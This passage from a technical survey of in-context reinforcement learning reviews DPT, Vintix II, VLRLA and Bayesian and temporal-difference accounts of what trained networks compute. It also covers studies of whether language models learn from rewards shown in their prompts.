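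Berkes and colleagues compared SPICE with DPT using deliberately bad labels. In five-armed bandits, the label for each training task was a random arm, and that arm appeared more often than the others in the recordings. A network can predict such a label by picking the arm that appears most often in the recording, regardless of its rewards. DPT's total regret after 500 pulls was about a hundred times that of SPICE. In Dark Room, the recordings came from random walks, and the label was the last action in the recording. SPICE soon found held-out goals, while DPT received almost no reward.

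These tests violate DPT's central requirement, so its failure is unsurprising. They show what happens when an imitator is trained on labels unrelated to reward, but not how DPT performs when labels are only somewhat wrong. Much of SPICE's success also comes from a rule that Berkes and colleagues wrote by hand. In the bandits, SPICE closely tracked UCB, which needs no training, so that result is little evidence of what the training contributed. The Dark Room result is better evidence for the learned part, because the agent had only 100 steps. Berkes and colleagues prove that bad training data add only a fixed amount of regret, but for tasks with several steps, the proof assumes that the value estimates drawn from experience are correct on average. They also warn that a badly chosen similarity measure or an overconfident first guess can slow adaptation.

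Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, change the training objective instead. Their transformer learns the value of each action in context by minimising

$$\left(\hat{Q}(h_t, a_t) - \left[\,r_t + \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(h_{t+1}, a')\right]\right)^2,$$

where h is the history including the current state. A recorded action now only shows what followed from it. If a random walker steps onto the goal by accident, the network learns that this step is valuable, even if the walker then wandered off. With random recordings, this objective did much better than predicting the recorded actions.

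It still needs recordings that cover the useful actions. The recordings contain no reward for an action that nobody tried, and the maximum in the formula tends to select overestimated values. Run and Ding add that, at deployment, even a good value estimate leads to bad actions if the context holds evidence that no longer applies.

### Vintix II: one model for ten domains

Lee and colleagues tested DPT in small worlds with a few possible actions. *Vintix II* applies DPT to 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and heating buildings. To get varied contexts, its developers added different amounts of noise to the actions of trained agents, which produced about 710 million transitions of uneven quality. They labelled each state with the action the trained agent would have chosen without noise, so the labels are only as good as those agents, which may not be optimal.

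Continuous actions required another change, because a network that predicts a single average action may steer a car into an obstacle it could pass on either side. *Vintix II* uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually moves it towards one plausible action, so the agent picks one side. The transformer has 928 million weights, reads about 4,000 steps in shuffled order and has no position codes.

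The developers tested the model on 46 held-out tasks. A score of 0% matches random actions, and 100% matches the trained agent that would have supplied the labels. With 2,500 steps of demonstrations in the context, the model scored 102% in driving, 100% in a set of classical control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains about energy use in buildings. It did worse without demonstrations in two domains, Meta-World's ML45 and a set of tasks for two robot hands, both of which hold out whole tasks.

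With demonstrations, the model scored 63 percentage points higher on ML45 than its predecessor, which used Algorithm Distillation. This doesn't establish that DPT's objective is better, because the new model also had about three times as much data and a different way of producing actions.

On the training tasks, the model scored close to 100% in the first episode in four domains, so its scores there are weak evidence of learning from its own attempts. Meta-World tasks with familiar goals in new places are a clearer test. The developers kept each goal fixed across resets so the agent could learn its position from reward, and it reached 85% without demonstrations. REGENT, a rival model, scored 3 points lower with 100 expert episodes to draw on.

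The model can't work in an entirely new domain, because it has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same inputs and actions.

### VLRLA: a robot that finds out which plate is right

Histories don't have to come from a real learning run. *VLRLA* builds on a frozen vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A smaller network with Transformer-XL memory reads earlier attempts, including their rewards, and adjusts the frozen model's internal activations.

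In the main test of memory, a robot arm faces a green plate and a yellow plate and is instructed to put a power adapter "into the plate". Only one colour earns a reward, and nobody tells the robot which. In 44 runs, the success rate rose after the first episode, once the robot had a reward or failure to learn from, and kept rising over the following episodes.

The developers had only 185 recordings for this task, about 37 minutes of robot movement, and all of them showed a successful placement on a known plate. They made learning histories from these recordings by editing them:

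1. Take a recording in which the arm uses, say, the green plate, and remove the colour from the instruction.
2. Make two copies. Mark the first as rewarded and the second as unrewarded.
3. After the rewarded copy, add more recordings with the green plate. After the unrewarded copy, add recordings with the yellow one.

The two histories begin with the same images and movements, so the network can predict what comes next only from the reward. The test is therefore good evidence that the robot uses reward from an earlier episode. But the robot has only one thing to find out, a single unrewarded placement is enough to reveal it, and the training data explicitly showed the right response.

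For a fruit-placing task, the developers made histories from real improvement, though much of it came from human corrections. An operator corrected none of each episode at first, then a third, then two thirds, and finally all of it. The success rate in the recordings rose from 35% to 93% over these four stages. The trained robot succeeded in 19 of 45 first episodes and 28 of 45 fourth episodes, compared with 21 of 45 for the original model. Results for individual fruits are noisy because each had only 15 runs, and the success rate for grapes was the same in the first and fourth episodes.

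In simulation, the histories came from ordinary reinforcement learning on six tasks for a two-armed robot. The table shows average success rates on those six and on six new ones.

| Policy | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| Further training of the weights with reward (GRPO) | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| RoboTTT, adapting without reward | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| VLRLA, adapting with reward | 66.2% | 60.6% |

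On the new tasks, VLRLA came close to GRPO without changing its weights. However, most of its 7.3-point gain may not depend on reward, since RoboTTT gained 5.3 points without using reward. Some of the new tasks also resembled the training tasks, such as placing one object to the right of another after training on placing it to the left.

### Can these models do better than their data?

An imitator can improve on some of the behavior in its recordings. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes supervised training of this kind with two separate algorithms, one that collects the context and one that supplies the actions to imitate. The clearest improvements are over the algorithm that collects the context.

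Lee and colleagues tested DPT on bandits whose arms share hidden features, so that pulling one arm gives information about the others. They collected the contexts with a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. DPT learned to use the shared features, had much lower regret than this version of Thompson sampling, and came close to a specialised algorithm that receives the features in advance. It did better than the algorithm that collected its contexts because its labels were the best arms, which that algorithm didn't know.

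In another test, researchers trained DPT on expert demonstrations of two Dark Room tasks. Given the same kind of demonstrations, the model reached a third goal by joining parts of the two routes into a path that no recording showed in full.

Algorithm Distillation can learn faster than its source, even though it has no better labels to draw on. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of their 2,000-episode histories, so the transformer learned to make ten episodes' progress in one and improved much faster than the source agent. It also improved much faster than its source with full histories when the source was a group of agents that shared what they learned, because each agent's record showed faster progress than its own experience could explain. In both cases, the speed came from how Laskin and colleagues recorded or edited the data. The source algorithms still ended with slightly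 better policies.

Imitating the source algorithm closely can also be an advantage. In one set of bandits, the good arms were nearly always odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test. RL² adapted poorly. Algorithm Distillation had learned to imitate UCB, which treats odd and even arms alike, and it did nearly as well as UCB on the new bandits.

The objection is strongest for the quality of the target actions. DPT failed when Berkes and colleagues used labels unrelated to reward, and *Vintix II* reached 102% in driving, barely above the level of the agents it learned to imitate. Methods that learn values can do better than the recorded agents because they take their targets from rewards rather than from those agents' choices. Exploration is harder to learn from recordings, and the *Vintix II* paper lists it as a weakness of its model.

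## What the trained network computes

Algorithm Distillation trains a network to copy a learning algorithm, so finding such an algorithm inside the network would be unsurprising. RL² trains the network only to collect reward, without specifying how it should turn its history into better actions, so what it computes is less clear. Researchers have proposed three answers: the network infers which task it faces by Bayesian inference, each layer carries out one step of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or the network works out routes and directions from stored memories in ways that match no textbook method. The same network can fit more than one of these descriptions, because Bayesian inference describes what the network should output, while the other two describe the steps that produce the output.

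### Why the best policy is Bayesian

Over millions of meta-training lifetimes, an agent can have exactly the same history in different tasks. Tasks that make this history likely account for a larger share of the lifetimes that contain it. Each task's share is its posterior probability, which is the probability of the task given the history. The agent's own actions don't distort these shares, because it chose those actions without knowing the task. The network receives the same input in all these lifetimes, so it has to respond the same way in each. The response with the highest average reward is therefore the best response to a mixture of tasks weighted by the posterior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Meta-training pushes a network towards Bayesian behaviour even though the network is never given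 the task's identity and nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

A single slot-machine arm shows what such a network has to remember. The arm pays 1 with an unknown probability p, and every p between 0 and 1 is equally common in training. After w wins and l losses, the posterior is a Beta distribution:

$$P(p \mid w, l) \;\propto\; p^{\,w}(1-p)^{\,l}, \qquad P(\text{next pull wins}) = \frac{w+1}{w+l+2}.$$

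The predicted chance of a win starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after a win, and returns to 1/2 if the next pull loses. A loss followed by a win also leads back to 1/2. Because the order of results doesn't affect the prediction, counts of wins and losses are enough in a bandit. These counts are a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant. Twenty pulls can produce over a million sequences of wins and losses, but only 21 pairs of counts.

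The best policy also considers how the next pull will change the counts. Suppose arm A is known to pay with probability 0.55, and arm B is the unknown arm, which the agent has never pulled. With one pull left, A is better, at 0.55 against 0.50. With two pulls left, pulling A twice earns 1.10. If the agent pulls B first, it can stay with B after a win (now worth 2/3) and switch to A after a loss, which earns

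$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.55 \approx 1.108.$$

Thompson sampling uses the same posterior but ignores how many pulls remain. Before any pulls, the value it samples for arm B has a 45% chance of exceeding 0.55, so it chooses B 45% of the time, even when only one pull is left. Ortega and colleagues point out that training on the correct actions for each task, as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) later did, leads to Thompson sampling. Training on summed reward instead leads to the policy that makes the best use of the remaining pulls.

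The argument applies only if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it. RL² performed worse than the Gittins index in the hardest bandits, so training doesn't always find the best policy.

### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs on 14 small tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimum.

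Two agents can behave alike and still compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They trained a small network to translate each LSTM state into a state of the Bayesian agent, such as a pair of win and loss counts. The Bayesian agent's output from the translated state was close to the LSTM's output. Translating in the other direction worked less well, and Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because the LSTMs store more than they need. For example, win-loss-win and loss-win-win give the Bayesian agent the same counts but may leave an LSTM in two different states, in which case the counts aren't enough to determine the LSTM's state.

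Comparing outputs matters because translating states is too easy a test. In the bandits, untrained LSTMs often did about as well on this test as trained ones. A recurrent network with random weights is likely to give every history its own state, so a translator can recover the counts even if the network has not learned to use them. Training the network to predict its future observations may make its states more orderly. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds this prediction to meta-reinforcement learning and compares both behaviour and internal states with the Bayesian solution.

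### Is in-context reinforcement learning posterior sampling?

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT amounts to Thompson sampling under idealised conditions, including unlimited training data. In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues tested whether this holds for networks trained in practice, in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* Under their broad definition, a network counts as a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks, combined with some fixed way of acting in each task, reproduces its action probabilities. The network doesn't have to store a posterior. From this definition they derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

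The first condition is that contexts with the same sufficient statistic produce the same action probabilities. Chen, Du and colleagues checked this by sorting the recorded pulls from lowest to highest reward, which leaves each arm's pull count and total reward unchanged. In bandits with continuous rewards, they also replaced each arm's rewards with different values with the same average.

The second condition, called the martingale property, is that the agent's action probabilities must not drift in a predictable direction. In the Beta example, the predicted chance of a win before any pulls is 1/2. One simulated pull moves it to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so the average is still 1/2. Testing this property requires the network to simulate future rewards as well as actions, which DPT can't do. Chen, Du and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward,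 while GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling and predicts the next pull and its reward.

The tested networks were small four-layer transformers trained on either 80,000 five-armed bandits or 800,000 ten-armed bandits whose payouts depended on shared features. Each test used 5,000 contexts or 5,000 imagined continuations. DPT failed all 56 tests of the first condition, and its two variants, DPT′ and GDPT, also failed all of theirs. On the martingale property, DPT′ failed every test and GDPT failed all but two. Yet in bandits with continuous rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, so good decisions are weak evidence that a network samples from a posterior.

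Sensitivity to order explains only part of the failure. Chen, Du and colleagues removed the position codes from DPT and DPT′ and made other changes so that order could have no effect. Both networks then passed the sorting test by design, but still failed when the rewards changed while the averages stayed the same.

These results are stronger evidence against exact posterior sampling than against approximate posterior sampling. With 5,000 samples, a test can detect a very small deviation, and the p-values don't measure its size. Some of the altered contexts were also unlike anything in training. Rewards in the training data varied around each arm's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the replacement noise had a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. An exact Bayesian agent would ignore that difference, but a network that is close to Bayesian on ordinary contexts may not.

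The martingale test is also questionable for DPT′, because this network learns to predict the reward of the best arm, which is higher on average than the reward of an arm that only looks promising. Even a perfect learner of that target could generate rewards that are too high and fail the test. GDPT doesn't have this problem, so its failures are better evidence. None of these tests covers agents trained on summed reward. Such an agent could be perfectly Bayesian without being a posterior sampler, because it should take the remaining pulls into account.

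### A value update in one attention layer

Even an exact match with Bayesian behaviour wouldn't show which steps a network takes. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) looks for those steps in a simpler problem than choosing actions. Its network reads a record of an agent following a fixed policy and predicts how much reward will follow from a given state.

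The standard algorithm for this is temporal-difference (TD) learning. It describes each state by a list of features φ and estimates the state's value as w·φ, where w is a list of adjustable numbers. After each recorded step, it compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For a record of n steps, one round of updates is

$$\delta_j = R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w^{\top}\phi_{j+1} - w^{\top}\phi_j, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \delta_j\,\phi_j,$$

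where α sets the size of the update. If a step turned out better than expected, δ is positive and the values of states like the starting one go up.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues found weights with which one attention layer performs exactly this update. They used linear attention, which skips the step that turns matches into proportions. The input has one column for each recorded step and a final column for the state in question:

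$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & \phi_{\text{query}} \\ \gamma\phi_1 & \cdots & \gamma\phi_n & 0 \\ R_1 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The layer changes only the bottom row. If z_j is the bottom entry of column j, the new entry is

$$z_j - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i} z_i\;\phi_i^{\top}\!\left(\phi_j - \gamma\phi_{j+1}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the recorded steps and the final column has no next state. At the start, z_j is just the reward, which is also the TD error when all value estimates are zero. Each layer then turns the old errors into the errors that remain after one more update. In the final column, the bottom entry becomes minus the estimated value of the state in question. The list w never appears in the network, but every output is what TD learning with that w would give.

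Two steps from the corridor are enough to compute this by hand. The agent moves from cell 4 to cell 5 without reward, then from cell 5 to the goal in cell 6 for a reward of 1. The step penalty is left out, each cell has its own feature, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. With two recorded steps, each update adds half of the error. All values start at zero, so the first layer gives

$$v(4) = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.9\times 0 - 0) = 0, \qquad v(5) = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5.$$

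The second layer repeats the calculation with the new values, and so on.

| After layer | Value of cell 4 | Value of cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correct value | 0.9 | 1 |

Each layer moves information about the reward back one cell. Cell 4 has no value until the second layer because its value depends on cell 5's, which the first layer computes.

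### Softmax attention and better policies

Practical transformers use ordinary attention, also called softmax attention. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, found weights for this case as well. Their layer computes

$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = v(s) + \sum_{k} K(s_k, s)\,\delta_k,$$

where K is the attention that state s pays to the recorded step that began in s_k. An error therefore changes the estimates of similar states most. Xie and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the correct values as the network gets deeper and the record longer, provided that the record visits every state and each state attends mostly to its own past visits. That second condition is strict. With a discount of 0.9, more than 95% of a state's attention must go to visits to that same state.

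*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the construction to two algorithms that improve a policy instead of only predicting reward. SARSA applies TD learning to state-action pairs, so the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic learning keeps a separate policy and makes an action more likely if its TD error was positive. One linear attention layer can compute either update. The layer outputs new parameters for the policy but doesn't choose actions itself. Ordinary software runs the policy and puts its experience into the next prompt.

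For actor-critic learning, the software also has to calculate in advance how each action's probability depends on the policy's parameters. When Liang and Lai gave the network the raw features instead, it no longer learned the exact update.

### What training is known to reach

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but proofs about whether training finds them are much weaker. Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer network, weights of a certain form keep that form during further training, on average over tasks. Some weights of this form carry out TD learning. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this form from a random start.

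Xie and colleagues prove that their weights minimise a training loss as first the context length and then the network's depth grows without limit. This loss measures how strongly TD training would still push the weights in any one direction, so training would have little tendency to move away from these weights. The proof doesn't show that training would reach them, and other weights may minimise the loss equally well.

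Liang and Lai prove that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. They train the network to reproduce the SARSA or actor-critic update itself, so the proof doesn't cover whether a network can discover such an algorithm from reward.

Experiments go further than the proofs. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer only to give good value estimates, using 4,000 random versions of a standard test problem and leaving all its weights free. The final weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched their construction. The same network could have represented another algorithm, residual gradient, but training produced TD learning. TD learning didn't appear when the features or the transition probabilities were the same in every task, which fits the earlier finding that networks need varied tasks to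 learn a general procedure.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with softmax attention after training on up to 3,000 tasks. Their evidence is weaker because they fixed some weights in advance and showed the training stage that best matched the construction. Liang and Lai's linear networks matched their constructions almost perfectly and, on 100 new problems, improved policies about as fast as the algorithms they had imitated. A softmax layer with a single attention head did less well.

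These experiments show that small networks can learn to implement TD learning when they are trained to estimate values, but not that agents trained to choose actions, such as AdA or ReLIC, also use it.

### Planning from stored memories

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the inside of a transformer that chooses actions. They trained it in the manner of DPT on two kinds of navigation problem: a 5×5 grid with a hidden reward, and a tree-shaped maze where the agent can stay put, go back towards the root or take one of two branches. The test maze had 127 states. Random vectors represented the places and changed in every test, so the network couldn't recognise a place from training. It read a record of another agent's exploration and then had to reach the reward from a given starting point.

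In the grid, the network usually did about as well as possible after the reward had appeared once in the record, even from starting points at least six steps away. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network found the shortest path in over 60% of tests, often through places that did not appear in the record. A random policy did so in 2%. Q-learning did much worse than the network with the same data.

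Textbooks divide reinforcement learning methods into two families. Model-free methods, such as TD learning, store how good each state or action is. Model-based methods store which state each action leads to and use this to plan a route. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of both.

If the network were model-free, its activations should encode the value of the agent's current state. Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders to read this value. They succeeded in the grid, but the activations matched straight-line distance to the reward better than they matched the value based on the moves available to the agent. In the tree, they could read the value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

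Planning a route at the moment of acting should require the network's memories of the places along the way. Fang and Rajan measured how much each memory influenced the decision. Memories of places near the agent and near the reward mattered, while those in between had little or no effect. They then blocked the current state's attention to places along the route, and the network still chose correctly when the blocked places were in the middle.

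Further tests of this kind suggested a different strategy for each problem. In the grid, the network first compares neighbouring steps in the record and assigns each place a position on a map. By the second layer, Fang and Rajan could decode the agent's coordinates and the direction of the reward. The network then moves in that direction. This calculation seems to happen in the second layer, where blocking memories near the agent or the reward made the network's choices worse.

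The tree has no such map, but the agent has to choose a branch in only six of its 127 states, those on the critical path from the root to the reward. In every other state except the reward itself, the correct move is back towards the root. The network marks the recorded steps that lie on the critical path. When it has to act, it looks up its memories of the current state. If they are marked, it reads the correct branch from them, and otherwise it goes back. Fang and Rajan tested this by restricting which memories the last layer could attend to. The decision didn't change when the layer could attend only to memories of the current state, but it got worse when only unmarked memories were allowed.

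The attention layers do much of this computation on the stored memories, before the network uses the current state. Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategies are neither model-free nor model-based. Their tests rule out planning a full route at the moment of action, which earlier researchers had inferred from the behaviour of recurrent agents. But marking a path outwards from the reward resembles a backward search done in advance, which one could reasonably call planning. Moving straight towards the goal is also a shortcut that suits an open grid. Testing the network with a wall across the room would show whether it can do anything more general.

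### Where the three accounts conflict

In all three accounts, the context changes the network's activations until they hold a useful summary of the task, and the training tasks determine which summary is useful. For example, a map of the grid is compatible with Bayesian inference, because every training grid had the same layout and an agent that knows this should use it.

TD learning and Bayesian inference give different answers when evidence is scarce. In the corridor calculation, the value of cell 5 was 0.5 after one layer, although the history already included a reward of 1. If every goal in training gave a reward of exactly 1, a Bayesian agent would set the value to 1 at once. To test which method a network uses, one could train two copies on different bandit tasks and give both the same history of one win. If the training arms' win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Bayesian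 network should put the chance of another win at 2/3. If most arms had high win rates, with a prior of Beta(8, 2), it should predict 9/11, or about 0.82. A fixed TD rule would make the same update in both copies, although training could partly hide the difference between the methods by adjusting the size of the update.

TD learning also fits badly with Fang and Rajan's network. If each place has its own feature, TD learning in the network's three layers can pass information about a reward back only three steps, yet the network found rewards at least six steps away. The argument isn't conclusive, because nearby places had similar features, which lets one update affect several places at once. A stricter test would give all places unrelated features and vary the distance to the reward. If performance drops sharply once the distance exceeds the number of layers, the network probably passes values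 back layer by layer.

Changing the network's internal values directly would give stronger evidence than either test. In Wang, Blaser and colleagues' construction, the entry for each recorded step holds that step's TD error. If that entry is changed partway through the calculation, the final value should move by exactly the amount the formula predicts. In Fang and Rajan's tree maze, adding the mark to a memory off the path should make the agent take a branch where it would otherwise turn back.

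The existing studies can't settle what the trained network computes, because each examined a different kind of network. The Bayesian comparisons used small recurrent networks and agents that play bandit tasks, the TD experiments mostly used value predictors with linear attention, and the navigation study used a transformer that was trained on correct actions and given exploration data it hadn't collected itself. The missing experiment is to run all these tests on one agent that learned from reward alone and gathers its own experience.

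## Language models that learn from their own attempts

Developers trained the agents in the earlier sections to use their history. A large language model can do something similar without extra training. When its prompt includes its earlier attempts and their rewards, its later attempts are often better. Researchers disagree about how much the rewards contribute to this improvement.

### Attempts and rewards in a prompt

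Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, use a simple loop:

1. Software builds a prompt from the task description, all earlier attempts with their rewards, and a short instruction.
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A reward function scores it. The score can come from a fixed rule, from the environment, or from the same language model with a different prompt.
4. The software adds the attempt and its score to the record, and the loop starts again.

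With q for the task description and τ for an attempt, the model makes attempt t using

$$\pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, C_t), \qquad C_t = (\tau_1, r_1, \ldots, \tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

In the corridor, the prompt for the second episode would list the eight moves from the first episode and show a reward next to the step into cell 6.

This setup is formally the same as in RL². But RL² agents are meta-trained to use their record well, whereas a general-purpose language model is trained mainly to predict text. That training may not have taught it to try something else after a low-scoring attempt. It may instead imitate the attempts in its prompt, because text often contains lists of similar items. However, its training also provides a lot of knowledge about kitchens, arithmetic and Python that a small agent trained from scratch would have to discover.

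A success after many attempts is weak evidence of learning, because a model that solves a puzzle on 5% of independent tries will solve it at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time. A fair test therefore gives the same number of tries to a model that can't see its earlier attempts and keeps its best try, a method called Best-of-N.

### The case that reward is enough

Song and colleagues argue that a language model can do reinforcement learning in its prompt when its only feedback is a number. Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the model has to combine four numbers into 24 with basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each step, it also scored how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, and these scores served as the rewards. The prompt alternated between instructions to try something unlike all the earlier attempts and instructions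 to earn a higher reward.

With the record in its prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for Best-of-N, 47% for Self-Refine and 44% for Reflexion. In the last two methods, the model criticises its own attempts in words. The same model produced the rewards, so they added no outside information, and the gain came from making better use of what GPT-4.1 could already work out.

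ScienceWorld, the text environment with science tasks, supplied the rewards itself. With the record, GPT-4.1 mini's best score on each task averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for Best-of-N. In a creative writing task, an automatic judge preferred the passages written with the record to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to Best-of-N's 94%.

The method also raised Qwen3-32B's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 22.5% to 46.7%. Song and colleagues write that it beats Self-Refine and Reflexion in all settings, but their results include ties and a few losses. In its reasoning mode, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 80.0% on AIME with the record and 83.3% with Self-Refine.

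Their best evidence for learning from reward comes from a task in which the model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized them. Its score measured how much of the real abstract's wording it recovered. With rewards in its prompt, the model kept improving over 200 attempts, while Best-of-N and Reflexion soon plateaued.

Song and colleagues also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B during the writing task. In 29% of them, attention to an earlier answer was correlated with its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to good answers and others to bad ones. The model's attention therefore reflects the rewards, although a correlation doesn't show that the rewards change what it writes.

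To test that, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and performance fell. It also fell when they kept only the latest three attempts. Performance was much worse when they left out the rewards and asked only for answers unlike the earlier ones, but this also removed the request for a better answer, so the two effects are hard to separate. They did not try giving the model false rewards.

### The same attempts with the wrong rewards

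Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran that test. They replaced each true reward r with its opposite,

$$r' = r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r,$$

so that the best attempt carried the worst score. In other runs they used random rewards or left the rewards out. A learner that relies on reward should get worse when the rewards are reversed. In the corridor, it should stay away from cell 6.

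Most of the tasks were Python problems from two collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each problem, with up to ten earlier attempts in its prompt. It also played ten episodes of each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. With true rewards, the model did clearly better than with no record of earlier attempts. Random rewards worked just as well, and so did attempts shown without rewards. Reversed rewards lowered performance slightly on the coding problems, but it stayed closer to the level with true rewards than to the level without a record.

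In that experiment, different rewards could lead to different attempts, which then appeared in later prompts. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every condition used the same five attempts and only the rewards differed. They tested six models on 30 problems from each coding collection, for a total of 360 pairs of model and problem. The record did not improve performance in 213 pairs. It helped in another 133, but true rewards did no better than random or reversed ones. True rewards beat both in only 14 pairs, or 3.9%.

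The figure of 14 somewhat exaggerates the case. The 213 pairs without improvement had no gain for rewards to explain, so the relevant share is 14 of 147, or about 10%. Ties also counted as evidence that rewards don't matter. If rewards had no effect and ties never occurred, true rewards would still come out on top in at least a third of these pairs by luck. They did so in only about a tenth, which suggests that ties were common, perhaps because a model solved some problems every time, whatever the rewards. Such problems can't show whether rewards have an effect.

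### Copying what is in the prompt

To find out what the record does instead, Kwon and colleagues put ten earlier attempts in the prompt, had Qwen-3.5-9B write 500 new programs, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten. Without the attempts in its prompt, the model matched the structure of one by chance 16.3% of the time. With the attempts but no rewards, it did so 34.3% of the time.

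They also measured how much a single attempt τ in the memory M raises the model's probability of writing it again:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\}),$$

averaged over the tokens of the program. For the worst of the ten attempts, the increase was 0.416, which makes each token about 50% more likely on average. Adding or reversing rewards changed such values by at most 0.058, or about 6% per token.

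True rewards made the model less likely to repeat the worst attempt (from 3.1% to 2.5%) and more likely to repeat the best (from 1.8% to 3.0%). Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect, raising the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Marking every attempt as a failure, or telling the model to try something different, barely reduced copying.

Damaging the attempts made little difference either. On MBPP+, the average reward was 0.245 with intact attempts, 0.243 with their lines shuffled, and 0.242 with a random token inserted to break the program. Replacing them with attempts at a different problem lowered the reward to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this is ordinary in-context learning from examples. Min and colleagues (2022) had found that in such learning, the form of the examples matters more than whether their labels are correct.

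ScienceWorld gives weaker evidence that the attempts need to be at the same task. The model scored −42.2 with the history it had built up over a whole run and −43.0 with attempts at another task. It did better, at −32.5, with ten attempts it had made independently, which is a problem for the idea that the record gets more useful as the agent learns.

### How far the two papers really disagree

Both papers find that a record of attempts can improve a language model's answers and that the model registers the rewards. They differ on how much of the improvement depends on the rewards, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

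Song and colleagues mostly used larger models than Kwon and colleagues, kept as much of the record as would fit and told the model when to explore. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and small or mid-range commercial ones, and their results on copying come from Qwen-3.5-9B alone. They showed at most ten attempts and studied only raw histories, without summaries or lessons. In ScienceWorld, the model had to answer with a single action and no explanation, so it could not reason about past scores in its answer. Kwon and colleagues report that prompting the model to explore, exploit or reason about rewards did not change the pattern, but they leave open whether much larger models would respond differently.

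The tasks may matter more than the models. A capable model can often judge a program from the problem description, so the test score adds little information. In ScienceWorld, the record also shows what each action did. LocoFormer and ReLIC adapt without reading past rewards for a similar reason. An agent that ignores false rewards may therefore still be learning from its attempts. If so, shuffling those attempts should lower its performance, but it didn't for Qwen-3.5-9B.

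Kwon and colleagues' tests make it hard to describe what small models do with raw histories as reinforcement learning. The tests don't overturn the result on unpublished abstracts, where the score gives the model information it can't get elsewhere. A bandit whose arms have invented names would be a cleaner test, because the rewards would be the only evidence about the arms. Reversing the rewards should then reverse the choices of any agent that learns from them.

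### Training across episodes

A model that tends to copy its earlier attempts will also explore poorly. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, raised this problem in 2024. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* summarises their finding that language-model agents do not explore robustly without substantial help. Song and colleagues also note that language models in bandit studies often needed such help and still lost to standard algorithms.

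Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because it usually rewards each attempt separately and so gives the model no reason to explore for the sake of the next one. LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, instead trains a language model on lifetimes of up to three episodes. Each episode starts from the same state, and the lifetime ends early if the agent succeeds. An action in episode n gets credit for

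$$G^{(n)}_t = g^{(n)}_t + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{ep}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}_0,$$

where g is the discounted reward within one episode, counted from the given step.

This is the objective of RL² with a separate discount for whole episodes. LaMer's usual setting of 0.6 counts the next episode at 60% of its value and the one after that at 36%, however many steps they take. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and training rewards the reflection according to the next episode's result.

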